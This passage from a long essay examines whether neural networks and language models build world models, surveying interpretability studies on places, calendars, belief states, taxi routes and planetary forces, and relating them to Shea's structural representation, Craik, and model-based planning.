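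The test would be hard to carry out. The tiny gains that Chen and colleagues found suggest that a trained model leaves little room for improvement. Researchers could loosen the two matches instead, which Williams also allows, but then they would have to show that they had not simply broken the model. A deeper problem is that text contains many statistical patterns. Sydney may be the city mentioned most often with Australia, but Canberra is surely the most common word after "the capital of Australia is". If researchers compared the facts with a crude count of which names occur together, the facts could come out ahead merely because the count was crude. A result in favor of the world would be convincing only if the comparison used the best available description of the text.

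None of the studies of places and dates described above made this comparison. Barenholtz came closest by removing the part of the activations that word vectors predict, but then measured how well a probe could read coordinates rather than how well the model could predict text. Barenholtz also asks for tests in which a place's location conflicts with the words in its name, such as items whose described location differs from what their names suggest.

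### Adding a vector to get a capital

Other research starts from computations that seem to use relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran the experiment in which adding a vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", reported in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters and found similar additions when models capitalised a word or put a verb into the past tense.

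The same vector worked for many countries, though not all. Shea requires this kind of systematic effect, and nobody has found it in Othello-GPT's rules for separate lines.

It is less clear whether the model responds to a relation between two activations. The activation for Poland might already contain information about Warsaw, and the added vector might only switch the output from the country's name to its capital. Williams speculates that the model instead computes the offset between France and Paris from the example in the prompt and then applies it to Poland, which would be relation-sensitivity.

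The mechanism also isn't evidence that models represent the world rather than text. The same kind of addition turns a word into its capitalised form or a verb into its past tense, and these are relations between words. Karkada and colleagues also cite earlier work by some of their team that derived such parallel offsets from word statistics alone. These experiments therefore show that models use the activations and that one operation works for many pairs, but they leave open both relation-sensitivity and whether the activations represent the world or text.

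### Does the calendar circle do any work?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in the activations of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle would be convenient for calculating dates. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day d sits at the angle 2πd/7. Friday is then 4/7 of a turn from Monday, and moving three days later adds another 3/7. This completes the circle and gives Monday, with no extra rule for passing the end of the week. After intervening on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use the circles for such date calculations.

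In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

Their main evidence comes from copying part of the model's activations from one problem into another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. This is strong evidence against the model adding months on a twelve-point circle, where 2 and 14 would be the same point. The model had often computed the right sum even when it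 gave the wrong month. For twenty months after October, it computed 30 but named the wrong month.

The circle of months was present all along in the activations for the word "August". But the model does the addition at the last token of the question, around layer 18, and probes could not reliably find the circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. This fits Karkada and colleagues' account that word statistics are enough to produce the circle, so it can appear whether or not a particular calculation needs it.

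Other circles do affect a model's answers. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons at layer 18 that help to add numbers, months, days and hours. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. The neurons fall into groups, each of which represents the sum on a circle of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A sum of 22 is 2/10 of the way around the circle of ten, 2/5 of the way around the circle of five, and at "even" on the circle of two. When the researchers moved the activations to new positions on these circles, the model's answers tended to change to match, for months and days as well as for numbers.

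The two studies may be compatible. Moving "August" to another point on its circle could change which month the model starts from, and so change the answer, even if the model does the sum with ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues also tested only one model, and others may work differently.

Neither study shows a structural representation of the calendar in Shea's sense. The number circles are organised, and the model uses them systematically, but it adds two codes to get a third, as the neurons that add firing rates do. This doesn't require the relation between two codes to represent the relation between two months. A better test would be to ask how many months there are from July to September, because the answer is a relation between months. Feucht and colleagues leave such questions for later work.

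The circle of days also does not seem to work as a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour shifts a day's activation towards the day before, as if the space between Monday and Tuesday stood for the hours between them. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved the activation by 6.3 degrees at most, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to clock time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

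They then gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance along a separate direction, which distinguishes late times from early ones, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model uses a code for the time of day that is almost perpendicular to the circle of days.

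Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. When a sentence left open whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. These results are evidence against treating every point on a smooth curve through the activations as having content, but the circle could still match the order of the days, because a map can consist of seven dots.

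### Counting characters

Printed text often has a fixed line width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to track how many characters the line already has, although its tokens are not single characters. It also has to infer the line width and determine whether the next word will fit. Anthropic researchers studied this task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). According to Karkada and colleagues' discussion of the study, the model's activations lie along a rippled curve, much like activations for calendar years, and the model uses such curves to predict when a new line should start.

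Predicting line breaks makes better use of relations than month arithmetic does. Whether a word fits depends on the gap between the line's current length and its full width, so the model must compare the two. If it finds the gap by comparing the positions of two activations, then a relation between vehicles represents a relation between lengths, and the model predicts line breaks correctly because the two relations match. That would meet Shea's conditions more clearly than the capitals or calendar examples do.

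There is also less doubt about what an activation represents when it tracks the length of a line of text. An activation for Oslo might represent the city or how people write its name, but line length is a property of the text itself, so there is no comparable alternative outside the text. The most promising case of structural representation in a language model is therefore one in which the model represents text.

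## When is a summary of past inputs a model of the world?

The best possible summary of a sequence can have the same structure as whatever produced it, so a summary statistic and a world model need not be opposites. The unit that only counts Othello moves is a poor summary as well as a poor model, because it leaves out most of what bears on the next move. It is fairer to compare a world model with a summary that leaves out nothing useful.

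### Which histories belong together?

A summary is a sufficient statistic for prediction if it predicts as well as the full history does. Let h be a history, T(h) the summary of it and F any continuation. T is sufficient when

P(F | h) = P(F | T(h))

for every h and F. A copy of the full history passes trivially, so what matters is how much a sufficient statistic can discard. Two histories are predictively equivalent if every continuation has the same probability after both. A summary loses nothing by treating equivalent histories alike, but it has to keep all others apart.

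Suppose a source produces zeros and ones. The next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9 if the number of ones so far is even, and with probability 0.3 if it is odd.

| History | Ones so far | Even or odd? | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | odd | 0.3 |
| 11 | 2 | even | 0.9 |
| 1011 | 3 | odd | 0.3 |

The histories 0 and 11 are equivalent, and they remain so whatever follows, because the same continuation adds the same number of ones to both. A system that stores the raw count can predict this source perfectly, but it distinguishes 0 from 11 even though the source behaves the same way after both. A system that stores only whether the count is even predicts just as well with two states. Like the source, it switches states on a 1 and stays in the same state on a 0.

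The even-or-odd summary satisfies Shea's definition of structural correspondence, but the raw count does not. Let H be the relation "a 1 leads from this state to that one" among the states of the source, and let V be the same relation among the states of the system. A count of 0 corresponds to even and a count of 3 to odd. H holds from even to odd, but V does not hold from 0 to 3, because a 1 raises the count only to 1. The raw count therefore fails the definition even though Shea allows several vehicles to correspond to one thing.

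The definition of equivalence mentions every continuation because two histories can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts listening at an unknown point in the cycle and hears either 01 or 10 should consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. But 01 can only be the start of a cycle, so a random bit and then a 0 must follow. After 10, the symbol two steps ahead is a 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that merged the two histories would therefore predict the symbol two steps ahead much less accurately, even though its next-symbol predictions would be no worse.

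### Belief states

Often a history leaves the state of the source uncertain. Suppose a machine is permanently in state A or state B, each equally likely at the outset, and a sensor reports the correct state 80 per cent of the time. If the sensor reports A, Bayes' rule gives the probability of A as

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A further report of A raises it to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

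This probability is called a belief state, although the term doesn't require anything to hold a belief. It is a sufficient statistic, because anyone who knows the probability is 0.94 can discard the reports that produced it. A report of A followed by a report of B returns the probability to 0.5, so this history is equivalent to having no reports.

If the hidden state can change, the update has to allow for the change as well. Let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and let T(x) be a table that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state while producing the symbol x. After x, the new belief state is

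η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A source of this kind is a hidden Markov model.

With two hidden states, every belief state is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points it can reach form a pattern that researchers can calculate in advance. Shai and colleagues predicted that a network trained on a source's output would arrange its activations in that pattern.

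Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. The source's belief states form a fractal of triangles within triangles. A linear probe that estimated the three probabilities in each belief state from the 64 activations in the last layer recovered the fractal, even when fitted on only a fifth of the data. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe's estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

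Mess3 is a weak test because its belief state is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. One can therefore recover the fractal of belief states from the output of any network that gives good probabilities. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require a world model to be emergent, which excludes anything a simple function can read from the output, so the fractal does not meet their condition.

Shai and colleagues got better evidence from a source that produces two random bits and then a bit that depends on whether they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between the next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the network retained distinctions that affect predictions of later symbols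 but not of the next one. However, the pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers.

Large language models show similar patterns without training on such sources. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, 2026) gave six publicly available models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the probes did better than the next-symbol probabilities could explain. But for most families, the probes also scored surprisingly well when the letters came from much simpler sources, so part of the high R² reflects how easily a large activation space can be fitted.

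Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the activations, replacing one belief state with another. Most models' predictions shifted to those that the new belief state implied, while a random belief state produced no such shift. The effect is hard to interpret because changing a belief state usually changes the next-symbol probabilities too. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled whether the rest of the belief state, beyond those probabilities, influences later predictions.

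### Same predictions, different sources

These experiments show that a network trained only to predict can acquire a summary that shares the structure of its source. But the summary shares only the structure that affects the symbols. Suppose someone alternates between tossing a fair silver coin and a fair copper coin, and records only heads or tails. The source has two states, but the probability of heads is 0.5 after every history, so an optimal predictor needs only one state. Representing which coin comes next would not improve a network's predictions of the record.

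Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to learn the structure of the smallest one. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) show that the smallest description can be very different from the usual sort of hidden mechanism. They trained networks on a process that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, but that a model with a single quantum bit can. The networks' activations formed a slice of the sphere in which physicists plot the states of a quantum bit. These activations match the most compact description of the predictions, whatever produced the strings. They don't imply that the networks represent an actual quantum bit, since the networks received ordinary strings of symbols.

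As with the line of cities from Cairo to Oslo, the structure does not determine which domain it represents. The machine with the 80 per cent sensor could be a valve that is open or closed, or a patient who is ill or well.

A belief-state pattern may not be a structural representation in Shea's sense either. The probability of each next symbol is a weighted sum of the coordinates of one belief state, so a network can make its prediction without relating that state to any other. Like bee dances, the activations could be an organised set of signals that the system uses one at a time. If the network computes each belief state from the previous one, the relation "an A leads from this belief state to that one" would be a better candidate for a relation it uses. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer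 representations* (2025) addresses this question and describes an algorithm for updating beliefs through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer.

A summary can be a model of its source to the extent that it merges histories that lead to the same state and separates those that lead to different states. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the network.

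### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised such a test for domains that work like a deterministic finite automaton, such as board games and street maps. These automata have a finite number of states, and each state determines which symbols are legal and which state each one leads to. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, the smallest automaton for a set of legal sequences has one state for each class of equivalent histories. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore legal from one but not the other, though even the shortest such continuation may be long.

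A model's ability to predict legal next moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

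They therefore compare longer continuations, and count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its symbols a probability above 0.01. Their compression score measures how often a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Two distinction scores, recall and precision, apply to histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the real differences in legal continuations that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences in the model's accepted continuations that are real. In the source of zeros and ones, a model would make a compression error if it treated 0 and 11 differently, and a distinction error if it treated 0 and 1 alike.

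For their main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One training set contained the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. For another, the researchers varied the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. The last column of the table shows how often a model still reached its destination legally when the researchers replaced one turn in ten, on average, with a random legal one.

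| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97 per cent of its attempts and also had a high probe score. Its failure on detours shows that neither accurate routes nor a high probe score guarantees a usable map.

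Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the model trained on random walks. Their algorithm added streets only when it couldn't fit a route to real ones. Some of the added streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much cleaner, so the model's errors were more than occasional slips, whether we call its map inaccurate or missing.

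The test results for that model are less clear than the drawing makes them look. The compression test uses 30 long continuations for each pair of histories, and the model fails if its results for the two histories differ on even one. If they differed on only 2.3 per cent of continuations, independently, it would pass about half the time (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The scores also depend on the threshold. At 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the same model scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall. At 0.000001, compression reaches 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold gives a coherent map. The models trained on shortest routes do badly on distinction at every threshold tested.

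They also applied the test to two versions of Othello-GPT. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for both measures of distinction. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.65 and 0.27 for distinction. When one move in ten was replaced at random, it completed only 5 per cent of games legally.

The compression score of zero should be interpreted with care, however, because two histories that allow the same legal moves can still warrant different predictions. Two championship games can reach the same position by different openings, and the openings can be evidence of the players' strength or style. An optimal predictor should then give different probabilities after the two histories, and a legal move that experts avoid may fall below the threshold after only one of them. Similarly, the streets a taxi driver has already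 avoided are evidence about traffic. The measure therefore penalises some distinctions that a good predictor ought to make. These distinctions don't explain the failures with detours, where the models produced illegal moves.

Large language models gave a similar result in 2024 on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different verdicts on further clues, which gave it a compression score of 0.21. The best of the eight models scored 0.53.

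Newer training methods have improved the taxi results only slightly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on the shortest routes to predict up to eight turns at once and to keep their predicted activations close to the activations that followed.

| Measure | Predicting one turn | Predicting eight turns, with the added constraint |
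|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations for equivalent histories | 0.693 | 0.851 |
| Compression | 0.108 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.285 |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 0.692 | 0.733 |

The activations for equivalent histories became much more alike, but the models still treated most of these histories differently, so similar activations are evidently not enough for similar behaviour.

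### From orbits to forces

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tests what a network learns easily after its original training. When many rules fit a few examples, every learner favours some of those rules over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. A network that has a model of the Othello board should favour rules that depend on the board.

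To test this, they labelled Othello positions 0 or 1 at random, giving the same label to every history that led to the same board. They trained a network further on 100 labelled examples, recorded its answers for other histories, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. One score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for the same board, and another measures how well it separates different boards. A perfect score on either is 1. They also trained networks on new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more discs.

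| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Started from random settings | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |

Learning Othello did not improve the first score and lowered the second, which Vafa and colleagues take as evidence against a world model. Yet it greatly improved the network's accuracy on a real question about the board. One reason for this difference may be that random labels are a poor test of structure. A network that represents similar boards with similar codes will tend to give the same answer for two boards that differ by one disc, which lowers its second score. A map-like representation could therefore score worse than an unstructured one.

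The network also separated boards with different legal moves better (0.625) than boards with the same legal moves (0.458), which is harder to explain away. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. So the networks seem to favour grouping histories by which moves are legal next, which is coarser than grouping them by board. Shai and colleagues' network trained on the source with matching bits suggests why, since by the last layer it had lost distinctions that didn't affect the next symbol. If further training draws mostly on the last layers, it can use little more than this grouping, even if earlier layers contain the whole board.

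In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. A simple method given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses predicted the forces well from the same examples.

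They also searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions of the force's strength. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

Part of this test depends on a planet's own mass, which orbits hardly reveal. The mass affects the force on the planet but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so histories that differ only in that mass are predictively equivalent, and a good predictor can discard it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the forces in one experiment and including two known forces from each test system in another. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect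 the motion. The results were still poor, so missing information about mass cannot be the whole explanation.

They gave a smaller version of the task to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems and the strength of the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

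*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network failed because of how its data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe could read coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distance inaccurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on it.

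Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, it predicted by fitting an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed a representation of Newton's force. The reason is that over a short interval Δt,

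r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration towards the sun. The first two terms are a linear function of the input. A network that cannot look further back has to compute the acceleration to do any better.

This reply doesn't conflict with the original finding. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that the study tested whether models had progressed from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

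The comparison also shows a limit of predictive equivalence. If we know the sun's mass, we can calculate a planet's ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel from its position and velocity, and vice versa. Kepler's summary and Newton's are both sufficient, and they group histories in exactly the same way. But the force is easier to compute from Newton's summary, where it follows directly, than from Kepler's, where someone would first have to work out the planet's distance from the sun and then discover the law. So even a perfect score for compression and distinction would not tell us which summary a network uses.

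### What a system can afford to forget

A system that acts may need even less than a system that predicts. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, borrow the idea of state abstraction from reinforcement learning. An abstraction groups states together and ignores the differences within each group. Suppose a robot stands at box B, which contains a letter, and has to move the letter to box C. There is also a key in box A. Li, Cao and Cheung distinguish three levels of detail:

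| What the abstraction preserves | What the robot must keep track of |
|---|---|
| How the world changes after any action | where it is, and where the letter and the key are |
| How good each action is for the goal | which objects are within reach, and how far it has to go |
| Which action is best now | that it should pick up the letter |

Only the most detailed level would let the robot work out what box A would contain if it moved the key. The others are enough to reach the goal but not to predict the world.

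Li, Cao and Cheung gave language models written tasks of this kind and trained probes to read each level from the activations at the latest token. Without extra training, Llama 2 and Mistral almost always failed the tasks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 3 to 88 per cent for the larger Llama 2 model and from 2 to 92 per cent for Mistral. The successful models mostly retained what mattered for the goal rather than the full state of the boxes. However, the description of the boxes was still in the input, where the model could look up details as needed. A detail missing from the latest token's activations may therefore be available elsewhere in the network.

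They also question what probes of Othello-GPT show. In their view, most of the board can be recovered from the set of legal moves, so a network trained only to predict legal moves would encode the board anyway. This seems too strong, given that Vafa and colleagues found different boards with the same legal moves. But predicting legal moves does require information about who owns many of the squares, and a probe cannot show whether the network would track a square that did not affect which moves are legal.

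Some recent agents keep their summary outside the network, where researchers can read it. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that turn an agent's observations into a short list of variables and discard the original text. For a household task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, the list includes the agent's location, the containers it has searched and what it is carrying. The variables fall into eight groups, and hiding any one of seven of them lowered the agents' success rate, by up to 36.1 percentage points.

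## Must a world model be something the system can run?

A road map can be accurate even though nothing on it moves. The modern idea that thinking depends on a model of the world started from a different kind of object, a machine that calculates what will happen next. If a world model has to be like that machine, a network that only tracks the state of a game board doesn't have one.

### Craik's tide predictor

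Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divided prediction into three steps. An engineer designing a bridge translates the girders and the train into numbers, reasons from those numbers to others, and translates the result back into a real bridge that bears the load. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor went through the same steps with pulleys on levers. The height of the tide at a port is roughly a sum of regular oscillations,

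h(t) = A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

and the machine added up movements that kept time with these oscillations, so it could trace next month's tides before they happened.

Craik suspected that the brain does the same with patterns of nerve activity. Craik used "model" for any physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. The tide predictor looks nothing like the sea, and Craik expected every model to break down somewhere. Models are useful because they are cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. That is why shipbuilders tested a small model of the *Queen Mary* in a tank, and why an animal does better to anticipate a danger than to meet it.

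We can put Craik's requirement in the terms of Shea's definition. Let g(v, a) be the vehicle that the model moves to from v under action a, and let T(s, a) be the state of the world that follows s under the same action. The model runs correctly when

f(g(v, a)) = T(f(v), a)

When a model runs correctly, stepping it and then reading off the state gives the same result as reading off the state and then letting the world step. If vehicles and states pair one to one, the relation "a leads from this vehicle to that one" matches "a leads from this state to that one". The model therefore has a structural correspondence with the world over time, even if its parts at any one moment are not arranged like the parts of the world.

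### Does every good regulator contain a model?

In *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, the philosopher Daniel Williams also finds in Craik the idea that the brain is a regulator, a device that keeps something steady despite disturbances. A well-known theorem seems to prove that a regulator must contain a model.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system whose state s varies and a regulator that responds with an action r. The state and action together produce an outcome, and the best regulator makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. Suppose a best regulator sometimes takes r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one action to the other could lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best. Every action it takes in a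 given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it could always take the same one without regulating any worse. The simplest best regulator thus has a function h that gives one action for each state, r = h(s).

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that some best regulator's actions are a function, h, of the system's states. They call this regulator a model for that reason, but h can be constant. Suppose a closed shutter keeps a room equally dark and dry in all weathers. A device that never opens the shutter is then a best regulator, and it counts as a model of the weather although it responds to sun, rain and wind in the same way. Even when h distinguishes between states, the relations among the actions need not match any relations among the states.

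Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of this. They remarked that isomorphism has so many definitions that "one could make practically any assertion one likes", and conceded that some best regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complicated. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* is harsher and suggests that their paper has the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper.

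Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a more general result by changing what counts as a model. Suppose there is a set of combined states of an agent and its surroundings from which nothing ever goes wrong. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with it in that set. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings. However, they depend on the observer's choices as well as on the agent, and they may be trivial. Under this interpretation, a device with only one internal state has only one belief, that its surroundings are somewhere in the safe range. Because even such a simple device can succeed at regulation, success doesn't guarantee an interesting model.

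### Planning from a list

Psychologists have better evidence of inner models from tasks in which planning and habit lead to different choices. In model-free learning, an animal repeats actions that have been rewarded, without recording what each one led to. In model-based learning, it stores the consequences of its actions and uses them to work out which action is best now. In Shea's example, an animal has learned an action that leads to water. A model-based learner can stop as soon as it is no longer thirsty, but a model-free learner has to find out over several attempts that the action is no longer rewarding.

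In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues separated the two strategies with a two-step task. Seventeen people each completed about 200 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols, which we can call L and R. L usually led to one coloured screen, say pink, but led to a blue one 30 per cent of the time, and R did the reverse. They then chose between two more symbols on that screen, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying out money.

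Suppose that someone chooses L, gets the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose L again. A model-based learner will reason that blue now looks better and that R is the usual way to get there. If the win raises the estimated value of blue from 0.5 to 0.6 while pink stays at 0.5, L is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and R is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The strategies disagree whenever the first choice has led to the less likely screen:

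| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| usual screen, won | repeat | repeat |
| unusual screen, won | repeat | switch |
| usual screen, lost | switch | switch |
| unusual screen, lost | switch | repeat |

People used both model-free and model-based values, with median weights of 61 per cent and 39 per cent in the mixture that best fitted their choices.

Shea says that this is not yet structural representation. A person could do the model-based calculation with one inner state for each screen and another for each probability, such as "L leads to pink, 0.7". These states would be like a printed list of distances between towns rather than a map. It is also hard to say that the stored probabilities explain success here, because *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which model-based planning earned no more on this task than model-free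 learning did.

Shea's example of a case that does involve structural representation is a task with longer sequences. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) trained people to move among six boxes with two buttons. From each box, each button led to a fixed next box and brought a gain or a loss, and people had to plan two to eight moves for the best total. On half the trials they had to enter the whole sequence before making any move. A program that looked ahead to the end of every possible sequence favoured the choice people made 77 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 91 per cent for a program that could stop exploring a branch early, especially after a large loss, and that also allowed for a learned attraction to some boxes. People cut branches short in this way even when it cost them money.

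Shea supposes that the brain state for box 1 tends to set off the state for box 2 or box 4, depending on which button the person has in mind. The order of the brain states would stand for the order in which one box leads to another, much as one place cell's activation of the next stands for nearness between places in the rat's environment. But Shea admits that nobody knows the details of the brain states and calls this a "how-possible" case.

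The admission matters because behaviour alone doesn't separate the two tasks. Six boxes and two buttons make twelve transitions. A program could store these as twelve separate lines, such as "box 1, left, box 2", and search them any number of steps ahead. It would be a runnable world model by any ordinary standard. Whether it was also a structural representation would depend on whether we count the order of the program's steps or only the stored lines. The order of the steps mirrors the order of the boxes, but the stored lines look like the look-up table that Shea excludes. So a system that can run its model may still fail Shea's conditions.

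### Models that engineers build in

AI researchers usually get a runnable model by building a part of the system for that purpose. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is the best-known early example. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. A second network predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action. A small controller chose the actions.

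In a game about dodging fireballs, the controller trained entirely inside the second network's predictions. At first it learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, which didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predictions more random, and the controller played the real game successfully. In a driving game, the second network could also be run ahead, but the controller never did this and instead used the network's internal state as a summary of the past. With this state as an extra input, the controller's average score rose from 632 to 906.

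A model of this kind may not contain a static world model. Li and colleagues point out that the whole predictor corresponds to the network in their definition, and that a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model. Such a network might predict the next frame well even if no simple function could recover the fireballs' positions from its activations.

The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learn to predict what follows from their actions and practise on imagined sequences. A version published in 2025 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without examples from people. Dreamer 4, from later the same year, learned to do this from recordings of play, without practising in the game itself. Dreamer's policy is trained on simulated sequences, but during play it picks each action directly from the model's current state, without running a simulation first.

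MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, plans before each decision. It turns the current position into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. It then computes the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move, and repeats this to search through many sequences of moves. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without a built-in simulator of the rules. Its training required the hidden states to lead to correct predictions of rewards, good moves and final results, but did not require them to correspond to positions on a board.

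### How much does a planner's model have to match?

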